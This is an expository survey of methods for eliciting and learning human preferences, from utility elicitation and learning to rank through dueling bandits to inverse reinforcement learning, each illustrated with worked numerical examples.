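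People can usually answer questions of this form. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out that comparing two computers is easy when they differ only in brand, and much harder when they also differ in speed, storage, screen, memory and price.

Here is a small network for Ana's parcels, with one arrow, from time to handover.

| Attribute | Depends on | Ana's preference, all else being equal |
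|---|---|---|
| Time | Nothing | Evening over morning |
| Handover | Time | In the evening, her door over a locker; in the morning, a locker over her door |
| Packaging | Nothing | Paper over plastic |

To find the best delivery, a program starts with the attributes that don't depend on any others and follows the arrows. It picks evening, then the door, then paper. If only morning slots remain, the same procedure picks a locker and paper.

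To show that Ana prefers one delivery to another, the program has to connect them by a chain of single changes, each covered by a table. With paper packaging throughout, one chain orders all four combinations:

evening, door > evening, locker > morning, locker > morning, door

Ana never compared an evening delivery to her door with a morning delivery to a locker, but her other statements imply which she prefers. They also imply that she would rather accept the worse handover than the worse time.

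But no chain connects an evening delivery to her door in plastic with an evening delivery to a locker in paper. Each has one fault, and a CP-net can't determine which fault is worse because its statements don't show how strong each preference is. Even when a chain exists, it may be long, and finding one is NP-hard for some networks without cycles. In 2001 Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Brafman added numbers to the tables, which turned the diagram into a compact utility function but brought back the problem of eliciting the numbers.

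### The question most likely to help

The two prenatal tests for Down's syndrome available around 2000 both raised the risk of miscarriage. One common policy recommended testing for every woman over 35. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. But the paper's model had 108 outcomes, and a conventional interview would have needed a series of standard gambles for each.

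In *Utility elicitation as a classification problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) matched each new user to a cluster of stored utility functions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making rational decisions using adaptive utility elicitation*, instead started from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. Their program updated this distribution after each answer and did not try to find a patient's exact utility function. With a full distribution, it could also calculate how much each possible question was expected to improve the decision.

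This quantity is the question's *expected value of information*. For each possible answer, the program works out which decision would then be best and what expected utility it would have. It averages these utilities over the answers and subtracts the expected utility of the best decision available now:

EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r) × max_d E[u(d) | r] − max_d E[u(d)]

Here r runs over the answers to question q, and d over the decisions.

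In a version of the earlier delivery robot example with new numbers, a fast delivery has a utility of 1 without damage and 0 with damage. The stairs lead to a fast delivery without damage with probability 0.6 and to one with damage otherwise, so their expected utility is 0.6. The ramp always leads to a slow delivery without damage, whose utility u is unknown. The program treats every value of u between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.5, so without further information it should choose the stairs.

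The program can ask whether the owner would take the slow delivery over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. This tests whether u is above 0.6.

- **Yes (probability 0.4):** u now averages 0.8, so the program chooses the ramp and expects 0.8.
- **No (probability 0.6):** u averages 0.3, so the program stays with the stairs and expects 0.6.

The average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. Testing whether u is above 0.5 would split the program's uncertainty evenly but be worth only 0.075. Testing whether u is above 0.1 would be worth nothing, because the program would choose the stairs after either answer.

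The best question falls at 0.6 because the stairs and the ramp are equally good there. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about an outcome always lies at a point where two strategies tie, at least when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so the program needs to check only a limited number of questions. It stops asking when the expected loss from acting on the information it has falls below a threshold.

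The researchers tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. They learned the distribution from four fifths of the women at a time and used the rest as simulated patients. With the looser of two thresholds, the program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked between 5.9 and 9.0 questions, and the loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The first question was typically far from the patient's indifference point, which should make it easier to answer than the close choices in a standard gamble interview.

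These are impressive results for a model with 108 outcomes, but no patient used the program, and the researchers assumed that a woman's utilities don't change with age. Some of the program's advice was also bad, which the averages don't show. The worst loss with the looser threshold was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes.

### Planning a series of questions

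Judging questions one at a time can lead a program to stop asking too early. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. Six of them form a ring, and the user loves two neighboring outcomes in it, but the program can't tell which two. It can choose a gamble between any two neighboring outcomes, each equally likely, or it can choose the seventh outcome, which has a utility of about 0.75 for every user.

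Suppose the program asks about outcome 6 and the user loves it. The other loved outcome must be 5 or 1. A gamble on 5 and 6 has an expected utility of about 0.95 if the other loved outcome is 5 and 0.5 if it is 1, which averages 0.725. The safe option is still better, so the answer doesn't change the decision. The same is true of every other single question, so a program that looks only one question ahead asks none. But a second answer could identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, while each question reduces utility by only 0.02.

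Boutilier treated the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the current state and has to infer it from observations. In an interview:

- the hidden state is the user's utility function, which does not change;
- the actions are the questions and the final decisions;
- the observations are the user's answers, some of which may be wrong;
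- each question has a cost, and a final decision earns its expected utility for that user.

Under a good policy for this process, the system asks a question if it might make a later question useful. The system also weighs the user's time against the quality of the decision.

The process is hard to solve because the possible utility functions and the possible questions each form a continuum. Boutilier approximated the value of each question with a quadratic function. With only four outcomes, the main part of the calculation took more than three hours, though the program could then choose each question in a fraction of a second. The approximations were loose enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Planning a whole sequence of questions is still the right way to frame the problem in principle, but most later systems looked only one question ahead.

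### Deciding without a prior

Both approaches depend on a prior distribution over utility functions, and someone whose preferences are unusual for that distribution may get poor advice. An alternative came in 2003 from Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. Their program keeps only the set U of utility functions that are consistent with the user's answers. The maximum regret of a decision d is the most that the user could lose by taking it:

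MR(d) = max over u in U and decisions d′ of [EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)]

where EU(d, u) is the expected utility of d if u is the user's true utility function. The program recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret.

In the robot example, the stairs have a utility of 0.6, and the ramp's utility is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. The maximum regret of a choice is the most utility it could lose compared with the better option. This is 0.4 for the stairs and 0.6 for the ramp, so the program recommends the stairs. If the owner then says that the ramp's utility is above 0.5, the ramp's maximum regret drops to 0.1, while that of the stairs stays at 0.4. The program switches to the ramp, which guarantees that the owner loses no more than 0.1, whatever distribution the owner's preferences are drawn from.

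Choosing questions by their worst possible answer worked badly. Often every question had a possible answer that would leave the maximum regret unchanged, so no question scored better than asking nothing. In tests on simulated bidders at auctions, the method always stalled within five questions. Wang and Boutilier did much better by choosing the question with the greatest expected reduction in maximum regret. This requires a probability for each answer, but the guaranteed limit on loss doesn't depend on the prior, so a poor prior can only waste questions. In an auction with 27 possible bids, the average guaranteed limit fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the true loss was under 0.1 after five.

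*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to catalogs with far too many products to list. One catalog described rental cars by 26 attributes, which allowed about 62 billion combinations. The researchers assumed that utility was a sum of parts, each depending on at most five attributes. Their best strategy compared the car the program would recommend with the rival that would cause the most regret, and asked about the most uncertain part of either. After 80 questions, the maximum regret had fallen from 18% of the best car's utility to under 2%.

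Always halving the largest remaining uncertainty, much as polyhedral conjoint analysis does, was far less effective because it used questions on combinations that no company could supply. The conjoint researchers wanted accurate part-worths because they were designing new products, but an assistant that only has to pick a car doesn't need most of them.

Minimax regret has a reputation for being too cautious, because it gives a very unlikely utility function as much influence as a typical one. Boutilier and colleagues replied that good priors are hard to obtain and that a few questions usually shrink the worst case anyway. They also reported that companies buying supplies didn't want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low. This is a reasonable defense for large purchases. But the 80 questions would be a lot to ask of someone renting a car for the weekend, and the simulated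 customers never made a mistake. A single wrong answer could exclude the true utility function, as in the first polyhedral surveys, and make the guarantee false.

### Learning to rank from clicks

Other researchers tried to avoid interviews. A search engine has to order thousands of pages without asking users about gambles, but it has records of what they do. In the late 1990s William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer divided the ordering task into two parts. Their program first learned a function PREF(a, b), which gave a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the evidence favored putting a above b. The number came from a weighted vote of simple ranking rules, and the program reduced the weight of rules that conflicted with people's feedback. It then searched for the order that best matched these pairwise preferences.

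The preferences may form a cycle. Suppose PREF is 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, which makes it 0.4 for A over C. The order A, B, C satisfies the two stronger preferences and violates the weakest, for a total agreement of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.9, the highest of any order. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but Cohen, Schapire and Singer proved that a greedy method always achieves at least half the best possible agreement. At each step, the method scores every remaining item by adding the PREF values for it over the other remaining items and subtracting the values for those items over it. It then places the item with the highest score next in the order.

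In 2002 Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, showed how to infer preferences between search results from clicks. People click mostly on results near the top, so a click alone does not show that a page is good. But if a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, the user probably looked at result 2 and passed over it, so Joachims inferred a preference for 3 over 2. The click on 7 likewise gives preferences for 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6.

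Joachims scored each page by a weighted sum of features, such as its rank in other search engines and the words it shared with the query. The *ranking support vector machine* finds small weights that put the preferred page at least one point ahead in as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each shortfall. McFadden's model of commuters used the same kind of weighted sum and differed mainly in how it penalized errors. Every preference inferred from clicks contradicts the existing order, so reversing the list would satisfy them all. Joachims therefore also required clicked pages to rank above pages drawn at random.

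About 20 researchers and students then used a search engine that combined results from several others, and Joachims trained its ranking on their clicks from 260 queries. To compare the learned ranking with Google's, he merged the two into one list, so that users saw nearly equal numbers of top results from each and did not know which was which. Users clicked on more of the learned ranking's results in 29 of 88 queries and more of Google's in 13. The other 46 were ties or had no clicks. The experiment shows that clicks from a few hundred queries can improve a ranking for the people who made them. It doesn't show that Joachims had built a better search engine for the public, because the users were a small, specialized group and the engine could draw on Google's own results.

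Clicks are biased evidence of what people prefer. In 2005 Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes during searches and found that the students favored the top results even when the experimenters had secretly reversed the list. Comparing clicked pages with skipped ones reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

### Gaussian processes and a name for the field

A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference for a medium-sized car over both a small and a large one unless somebody adds a feature for it. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani removed this restriction in 2005 with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. They combined it with Thurstone's model. If f is the unknown utility function and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each judgment, then

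P(a beats b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve up to a point. This is Case V from 1927, except that items no longer have separate scores. They share a function, so a comparison of two items also provides information about others like them.

In an example with three cars, each car's utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any comparisons. The utilities of A and B are uncorrelated, while C's utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0.1 with B's. If a customer picks A over B once, and σ is 1, the expected utility of A rises to 0.40 and that of B falls to −0.40. C's rises to 0.28, although the customer has never seen it. A car whose utility was uncorrelated with both A's and B's would stay at 0, with its uncertainty unchanged.

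A program can use the model's uncertainty estimates to choose which questions to ask. In 2007 Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh used this approach to help people find a particular look for a material in computer graphics. Users picked the better of two images, which is far easier than setting the numbers that control shine and texture, and the program used their choices to select the next pair.

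Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier did most to establish *preference learning* as the name for this branch of machine learning, first in work on pairwise ranking and then in a 2010 book with that title. They distinguished three tasks. *Label ranking* predicts how a new person would order a fixed set of options, such as five delivery services. *Object ranking* orders new items from their features, as Joachims's search engine did. *Instance ranking* orders items after learning from examples labelled with ordered classes, such as papers that reviewers have marked reject, borderline or accept. Programs for all three tasks mostly learn from existing data, whereas elicitation is largely about choosing which data to collect.

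### Dueling bandits

Even when a program learns only from comparisons, the choice of pairs can affect what it learns. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores matches people's true choice probabilities, the usual fitting procedure finds the closest match, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Two companies with the same customers could therefore get different scores if they showed those customers different pairs.

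In 2009 Yisong Yue and Joachims asked how a search engine should pick its comparisons while people are using it. In the standard *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a gambler tries several machines, sees what each pays and wants to lose as little as possible while finding the best. In Yue and Joachims's *dueling bandits* problem, the program picks two options and learns only which one won. If A is the best option, the loss from comparing B with C is

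[P(A beats B) − ½] + [P(A beats C) − ½]

If A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, comparing B with C adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 to the loss. Comparing A with itself adds no loss but gives the program no information. The program has to try inferior options often enough to find A without annoying too many users. Researchers call the total loss over many searches regret, whereas Boutilier's regret concerns the worst case for a single decision.

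Yue and Joachims applied this to a search engine whose ranking depends on a list of weights. The engine makes a small random change to the weights, merges the old and new rankings into one list, and checks which ranking gets more clicks. If the new one does, the engine moves its weights a little in that direction. They proved that, under some smoothness assumptions, the average loss per search shrinks toward zero, even though the engine never gets a numerical reward. The proof also requires a best set of weights that beats all the others, so lasting cycles in people's preferences would be a problem here too. Researchers later used related methods to choose which robot behaviors to show people for comparison.

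### What programmers still had to supply

All of these methods required someone to describe the options in advance. The prenatal model's 108 outcomes came from five attributes, and 20 yes-or-no attributes would give more than a million. Boutilier and colleagues could handle 62 billion possible rental cars only because they had specified which attributes interacted, and they left open how a program might learn this. Joachims's ranking function could use only the features he had given it.

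Gaussian processes seem more flexible, but they need a measure of similarity, which in practice was again based on a list of attributes. For text, researchers at the time often used word counts, which would make "the treatment is safe" and "the treatment is not safe" nearly the same answer.

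## Inferring rewards from behavior, 1964 to 2010

Unlike a survey answer or a click, which records a single choice, a courier's route or a pilot's maneuver is a long series of actions, many of which make sense only in light of what comes later. To infer what the courier wants, an observer has to compare the whole route with the others the courier could have taken. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists each came to this problem separately.

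### Kalman's controllers and Zurcher's buses

Engineers usually choose a cost function and then calculate the controller that minimizes it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman started with the controller and asked which cost functions, if any, would make it optimal. He solved this for single-input systems, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), and a general method for linear systems followed only in 1994.

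Suppose a boat is a distance x off course, and x grows at a rate equal to x unless the autopilot pushes back with a force u = kx. The autopilot's designer wanted to minimize the total over time of qx² + u², where q is the importance of staying on course relative to saving effort. The best controller has k = 1 + √(1 + q), so an observer who measures k can calculate q = k² − 2k. If k is 3, q is also 3. If k is 1.5, the boat still returns to its course, but q would have to be −0.75, which would mean the designer preferred being off course. Some controllers that work are therefore not optimal for any sensible objective of this form.

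The economist John Rust studied a person instead. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided every month whether to replace each bus's engine. In a 1987 paper, Rust assumed that Zurcher was minimizing expected costs over all future months. Maintenance costs rose with mileage, and a replacement was expensive but reset the mileage to zero. Rust added Gumbel noise to the value of each option, to stand for things Zurcher knew about a bus that were missing from the data. If v is the value of an option, including its expected consequences in later months, then

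P(replace) = 1 / (1 + e^(v(keep) − v(replace)))

Rust's model is McFadden's logit with expected future costs included in the utilities. To fit it, Rust guessed the costs, solved the Bellman equation for the values, calculated how likely Zurcher's actual decisions were under that guess, then improved the guess and repeated the process. The data covered 104 buses over ten years.

Rust could have predicted Zurcher's decisions more simply by tabulating how often he replaced engines at each mileage, but the table would no longer be reliable if the price of engines doubled. Someone who knows the costs can solve the problem again with the new price. Computer scientists later gave much the same reason for learning a reward function instead of copying actions.

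### Russell's version of the problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for artificial intelligence and called it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The task is to find the reward function that an agent is maximizing, given records of its behavior and sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

One motive was to understand animals. Biologists who modeled a foraging bee as a reinforcement learner had to assume a reward, such as the amount of nectar. A real bee might also care about flying time, wind and predators, and nobody can work out by introspection how much weight it gives each one. Russell cited two studies of horses that show how such an assumption can go wrong. In 1981 Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor found that horses move at speeds that save energy within each gait. In 1991 Claire Farley and Taylor found that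 horses switch from a trot to a gallop when the force on their legs reaches a critical level, even though galloping at that speed takes more energy than trotting.

The other motive was to build machines that learn a task by watching someone do it. Russell also cited Rust and a decision analysis textbook by Keeney and Raiffa, so IRL was connected to the older fields at the start. That connection didn't last, and the best-known IRL papers of 2004 and 2008 cite neither Rust nor McFadden.

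### Zero reward explains everything

Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different action once and then following the policy again would do no better.

Take the delivery robot again, with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that an expert courier always uses the ramp. Let d be the unknown reward for reaching the door and x the unknown penalty for a slip on the stairs. The ramp is worth 0.9d. Trying the stairs once and then going back to the ramp is worth

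0.5d + 0.5 × (−x + 0.9 × 0.9d) = 0.905d − 0.5x

So the ramp is optimal whenever x is at least 0.01d. Ng and Russell put rewards on states and wrote the condition for a whole policy at once. If the policy always takes action a₁, then for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of every state under the policy, so the inequality requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under a₁ as under any other action.

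Setting every reward to zero always satisfies the condition, because all behavior is equally good for an agent that cares about nothing. This is a real problem because, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, an agent with no preferences may happen to act exactly like one that has them, so no algorithm that can recognize real preferences is also guaranteed to recognize indifference.

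Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose among the solutions. Their program maximizes the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, summed over all states. It limits the size of each reward and subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, so that most rewards end up at zero.

For the robot, the gap between the ramp and the stairs is 0.5x − 0.005d. With a limit of 10 and λ = 0.1, the program sets x to 10 and d to 0. The resulting reward heavily penalizes slipping and gives no value to reaching the door. This explains why the courier takes the ramp, but a robot with this reward would be indifferent between taking the ramp and staying at the depot, if staying were an option. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe Ng and Russell's proposal for unknown environments as an important first step, though not very practical or efficient.

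### Matching the expert's performance

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can do as well as its teacher without finding out what the teacher values. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might include which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something.

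A policy's *feature expectations*, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Its expected return is w·μ(π). If the robot's features are arrivals and slips, always taking the ramp has feature expectations of (0.9, 0) and always trying the stairs has (0.909, 0.909). With the original weights of 10 and −2, the returns are 9 and 7.3, as before.

Suppose the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

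|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The learner's return is therefore within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are. To find such a learner, Abbeel and Ng used a loop:

1. Estimate μ_E from demonstrations. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
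4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

If the robot starts with the stairs, the difference between the courier's feature expectations and its own is (−0.009, −0.909), so the weights are about −0.01 for arrivals and −1 for slips. The best policy for these weights is to take the ramp, which matches the courier exactly, so the loop stops. The robot now does as well as the courier, although its weights slightly penalize reaching the door. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm might never recover the true reward.

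The loop returns several policies, and whatever the true weights are, at least one of the policies is good enough. A designer can pick one by inspection, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to match the expert on average. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* later showed how to turn this mixture into a single policy with the same expected return.

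The number of demonstrations that guarantees success depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But the guarantee is very loose. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 10% of the largest possible return, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. In a test on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. A weak baseline, which copied the expert's action in squares seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more.

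Abbeel and Ng also built a highway simulator in which the car always drove faster than the traffic. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them very bad. For each style, the program ran 30 rounds of the loop, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by eye.

| Style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, program | Weight on collisions |
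|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers spent equal time in collisions, but the program gave a large weight to collisions only for the driver who was trying to cause them. This is encouraging, because the theory doesn't guarantee sensible weights. But the demonstration was small, and the researchers knew what the features were. They also had no true reward to check against, so they could judge the result only by how similar the driving looked.

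Matching works poorly when the teacher is bad. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the weights that make that policy look worst compared with the expert. They assumed that everyone knows which features are good and which are bad. If a clumsy courier has feature expectations of 0.8 arrivals and 0.1 slips, matching would reproduce the slips. Syed and Schapire's method would find the ramp, which is better on both counts and so beats the courier under any weights that reward arrivals and penalize slips.

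### Margins and mistakes

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and then no reward may make their behavior exactly optimal. Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich allowed for this in 2006 with *maximum-margin planning*. They looked for small weights under which each demonstrated route beats every alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between them. An alternative that departs from the demonstration at two intersections has to lose by 2 points, and one that departs at ten has to lose by 10. Each demonstration i may fall short by an amount ξᵢ, at a price C:

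minimize ‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·μ(expertᵢ) ≥ w·μ(π) + m(expertᵢ, π) − ξᵢ for every policy π

where m is the required margin. Joachims had used nearly the same penalty to rank search results. Zero weights are no longer a free solution, because every alternative would tie with the expert and miss its margin.

There are too many routes to check one by one, but the program only needs the one that comes closest to violating the constraint. It gives routes a bonus point for each departure from the demonstration and runs an ordinary route planner to get the best one. It then shifts the weights toward the features of the demonstrated route and away from those of the planner's route, and repeats. Slides from TU Darmstadt show this kind of training for Crusher, a large off-road vehicle that people drove by remote control to collect examples. The planner learned to keep to the road or avoid it,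 depending on which the examples did.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir took a different approach in 2007 and modeled the mistakes themselves. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. In their *Bayesian IRL*, the demonstrator picks actions with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b))

This is the *Boltzmann model* of behavior, named after a similar formula in physics. When α is zero, the demonstrator acts at random, and when α is very large, the demonstrator almost never makes a mistake. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) call α the rationality coefficient in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The formula is the same logit as in Rust's model. But Rust used the noise to represent facts that the economist couldn't see, whereas roboticists usually interpret it as human error, and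 choices alone can't show which interpretation is right.

Suppose the reward for reaching the door is 10, and the observer initially thinks the courier's reward for slipping is equally likely to be −2 or 0. With α = 1, a courier who minds slipping takes the ramp on 72% of mornings, and one who doesn't takes it on 48%. After seeing the courier take the ramp five mornings in a row, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability that the courier minds slipping from 50% to 89%. With α = 0.1, the probability rises only to 56%, because the observer attributes more of the behavior to chance.

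The mistakes are also evidence of how large the rewards are. A perfect courier takes the ramp every day whether a slip lowers the reward by 5 or 500. Under the model with α = 1, a courier who loses 5 by slipping still tries the stairs on about 8% of mornings, and one who loses 500 practically never does. Thurstone had used inconsistent judgments in the same way to measure distances between handwriting samples. However, doubling α and halving all the rewards would give the same predictions, so the mistakes only show the size of the rewards relative to the noise.

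Ramachandran and Amir's program sampled possible reward functions at random, choosing more probable ones more often. They proved that the optimal policy for the average of these reward functions minimizes expected loss. The sampling was slow because the program had to solve the planning problem again to test each candidate.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. If f is the list of a path's total features and θ the list of weights, then in an environment without chance events

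P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. Take three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model expects a driver to take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Every extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

To learn the weights, the program maximizes the likelihood of the observed routes. The log of a path's probability is θ·f − ln Z, and its slope with respect to θ is the path's own features minus the average features that the model expects. Over many demonstrations,

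slope = observed average features − expected features

Suppose the three routes have 2, 1 and 0 miles of highway and each highway mile has a weight of 1, which gives the rewards above. The model then predicts an average of 1.58 highway miles. If a driver took the routes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the observed average is 1.3. The slope is the observed average minus the predicted one, or −0.28, so the program lowers the weight. It stops at 0.47, where the model predicts route shares of 49%, 31% and 19% and the two averages agree.

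At that point the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies too. But many sets of probabilities give the right average. Taking the longest highway route 65% of the time and the route without highways 35% of the time would also average 1.3 miles, but it would imply a strong aversion to the middle route, and there is no evidence of such an aversion. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probabilities with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, because these add no preferences beyond what the features require. The exponential formula follows from that choice.

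Because a city has too many routes to list, the program works backward from the destination and calculates, for each road segment, the sum of exp(θ·f) over all ways of finishing the trip. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The program then works forward from the start to find how often a driver is expected to cross each segment, and calculates the expected features from these frequencies.

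Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
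|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of single turns, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann model of single turns, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Although the improvements were statistically significant, maximum entropy led the Boltzmann model of single turns by about one percentage point in distance. But it assigned the typical trip almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann model did, which matters for applications such as predicting a driver's destination from the first part of the trip.

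Ziebart and colleagues explained the advantage with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A model of individual turns gives each first road a probability of 50%, so the two routes that share one get 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each of the three routes a third. The researchers considered the uneven split a defect, but it would be the better prediction if the two routes differed only in their last block, because they would then be near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus. Transport researchers had already proposed corrections to the logit for overlapping routes.

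Chance events caused a more serious problem. Suppose a driver can choose between a certain reward of 9 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and −2. The approximation in the 2008 paper weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward, so it predicts a 58% chance that the driver takes the gamble, although the gamble's average reward is only 4. It treats the outcome almost as if the driver could choose it. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this with *maximum causal entropy*, in which each decision depends only on what the driver knows at the time. The predicted chance of taking the gamble then falls to less than 1%. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

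### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Under the noise models, a reward of zero everywhere could no longer explain all behavior, because someone who cared about nothing would choose at random. But the models still did not make the true reward identifiable. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown that a designer can assign any number Φ to each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward without changing the best policy, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next.

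For the robot, let Φ be 5 on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. Moving onto the ramp now earns 4.5, and moving from the ramp to the door earns 5 instead of 10. The ramp is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so watching the robot cannot distinguish the two reward functions. But if the discount factor changes to 0.5, the stairs are worth more under the original rewards (5.3 to 5), while the ramp is worth more under the altered ones (7 to 5.3). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, rewards that produce identical behavior at one discount factor can rank policies differently at another.

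Under maximum entropy, more than one reward function can still explain the same behavior, and this ambiguity is now well understood. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula in which any choice of state values determines exactly one reward function that produces the observed behavior. The reward is the log of the action's probability plus terms for the values of the current and next states. Direct preference optimization uses the same relationship to train language models without a separate reward model. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), a program fitted rewards to a single policy but did not recover the true ones.

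How close the inferred reward must be to the true one depends on its use. A robot that does the same job in the same building can use any reward that produces the right behavior. Answering Rust's question about engine prices, or Russell's about what bees want, requires a reward closer to the true one. Observing the same person in several environments helps, since a wrong reward that fits one of them will often fail in another. Contrasting good behavior with bad can also help. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) picks the reward that best separates the expert from a deliberately poor policy, and needed only a few examples from the poor policy in its experiments.

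### What the Stanford helicopters learned

The best-known success of apprenticeship learning was with radio-controlled helicopters at Stanford. By 2010 Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng had made them perform flips, rolls, loops and tic-tocs, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Most of what their program learned from the human pilot was not a reward function, so *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) is only partly right to list the helicopters among the achievements of IRL.

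The pilot's flights mainly supplied data for a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, so a program didn't have to experiment with random inputs, which tends to cause crashes. The flights also supplied the path to follow. Nobody could write down the exact path of a good tic-toc, and the pilot never flew a perfect one. In 2008 Coates, Abbeel and Ng treated several attempts as noisy copies of one intended path, stretched or compressed in time, and estimated that path. Because the pilot's errors differed from one attempt to the next, the estimate could be better than any single attempt. The controller then penalized departures from the estimated path.

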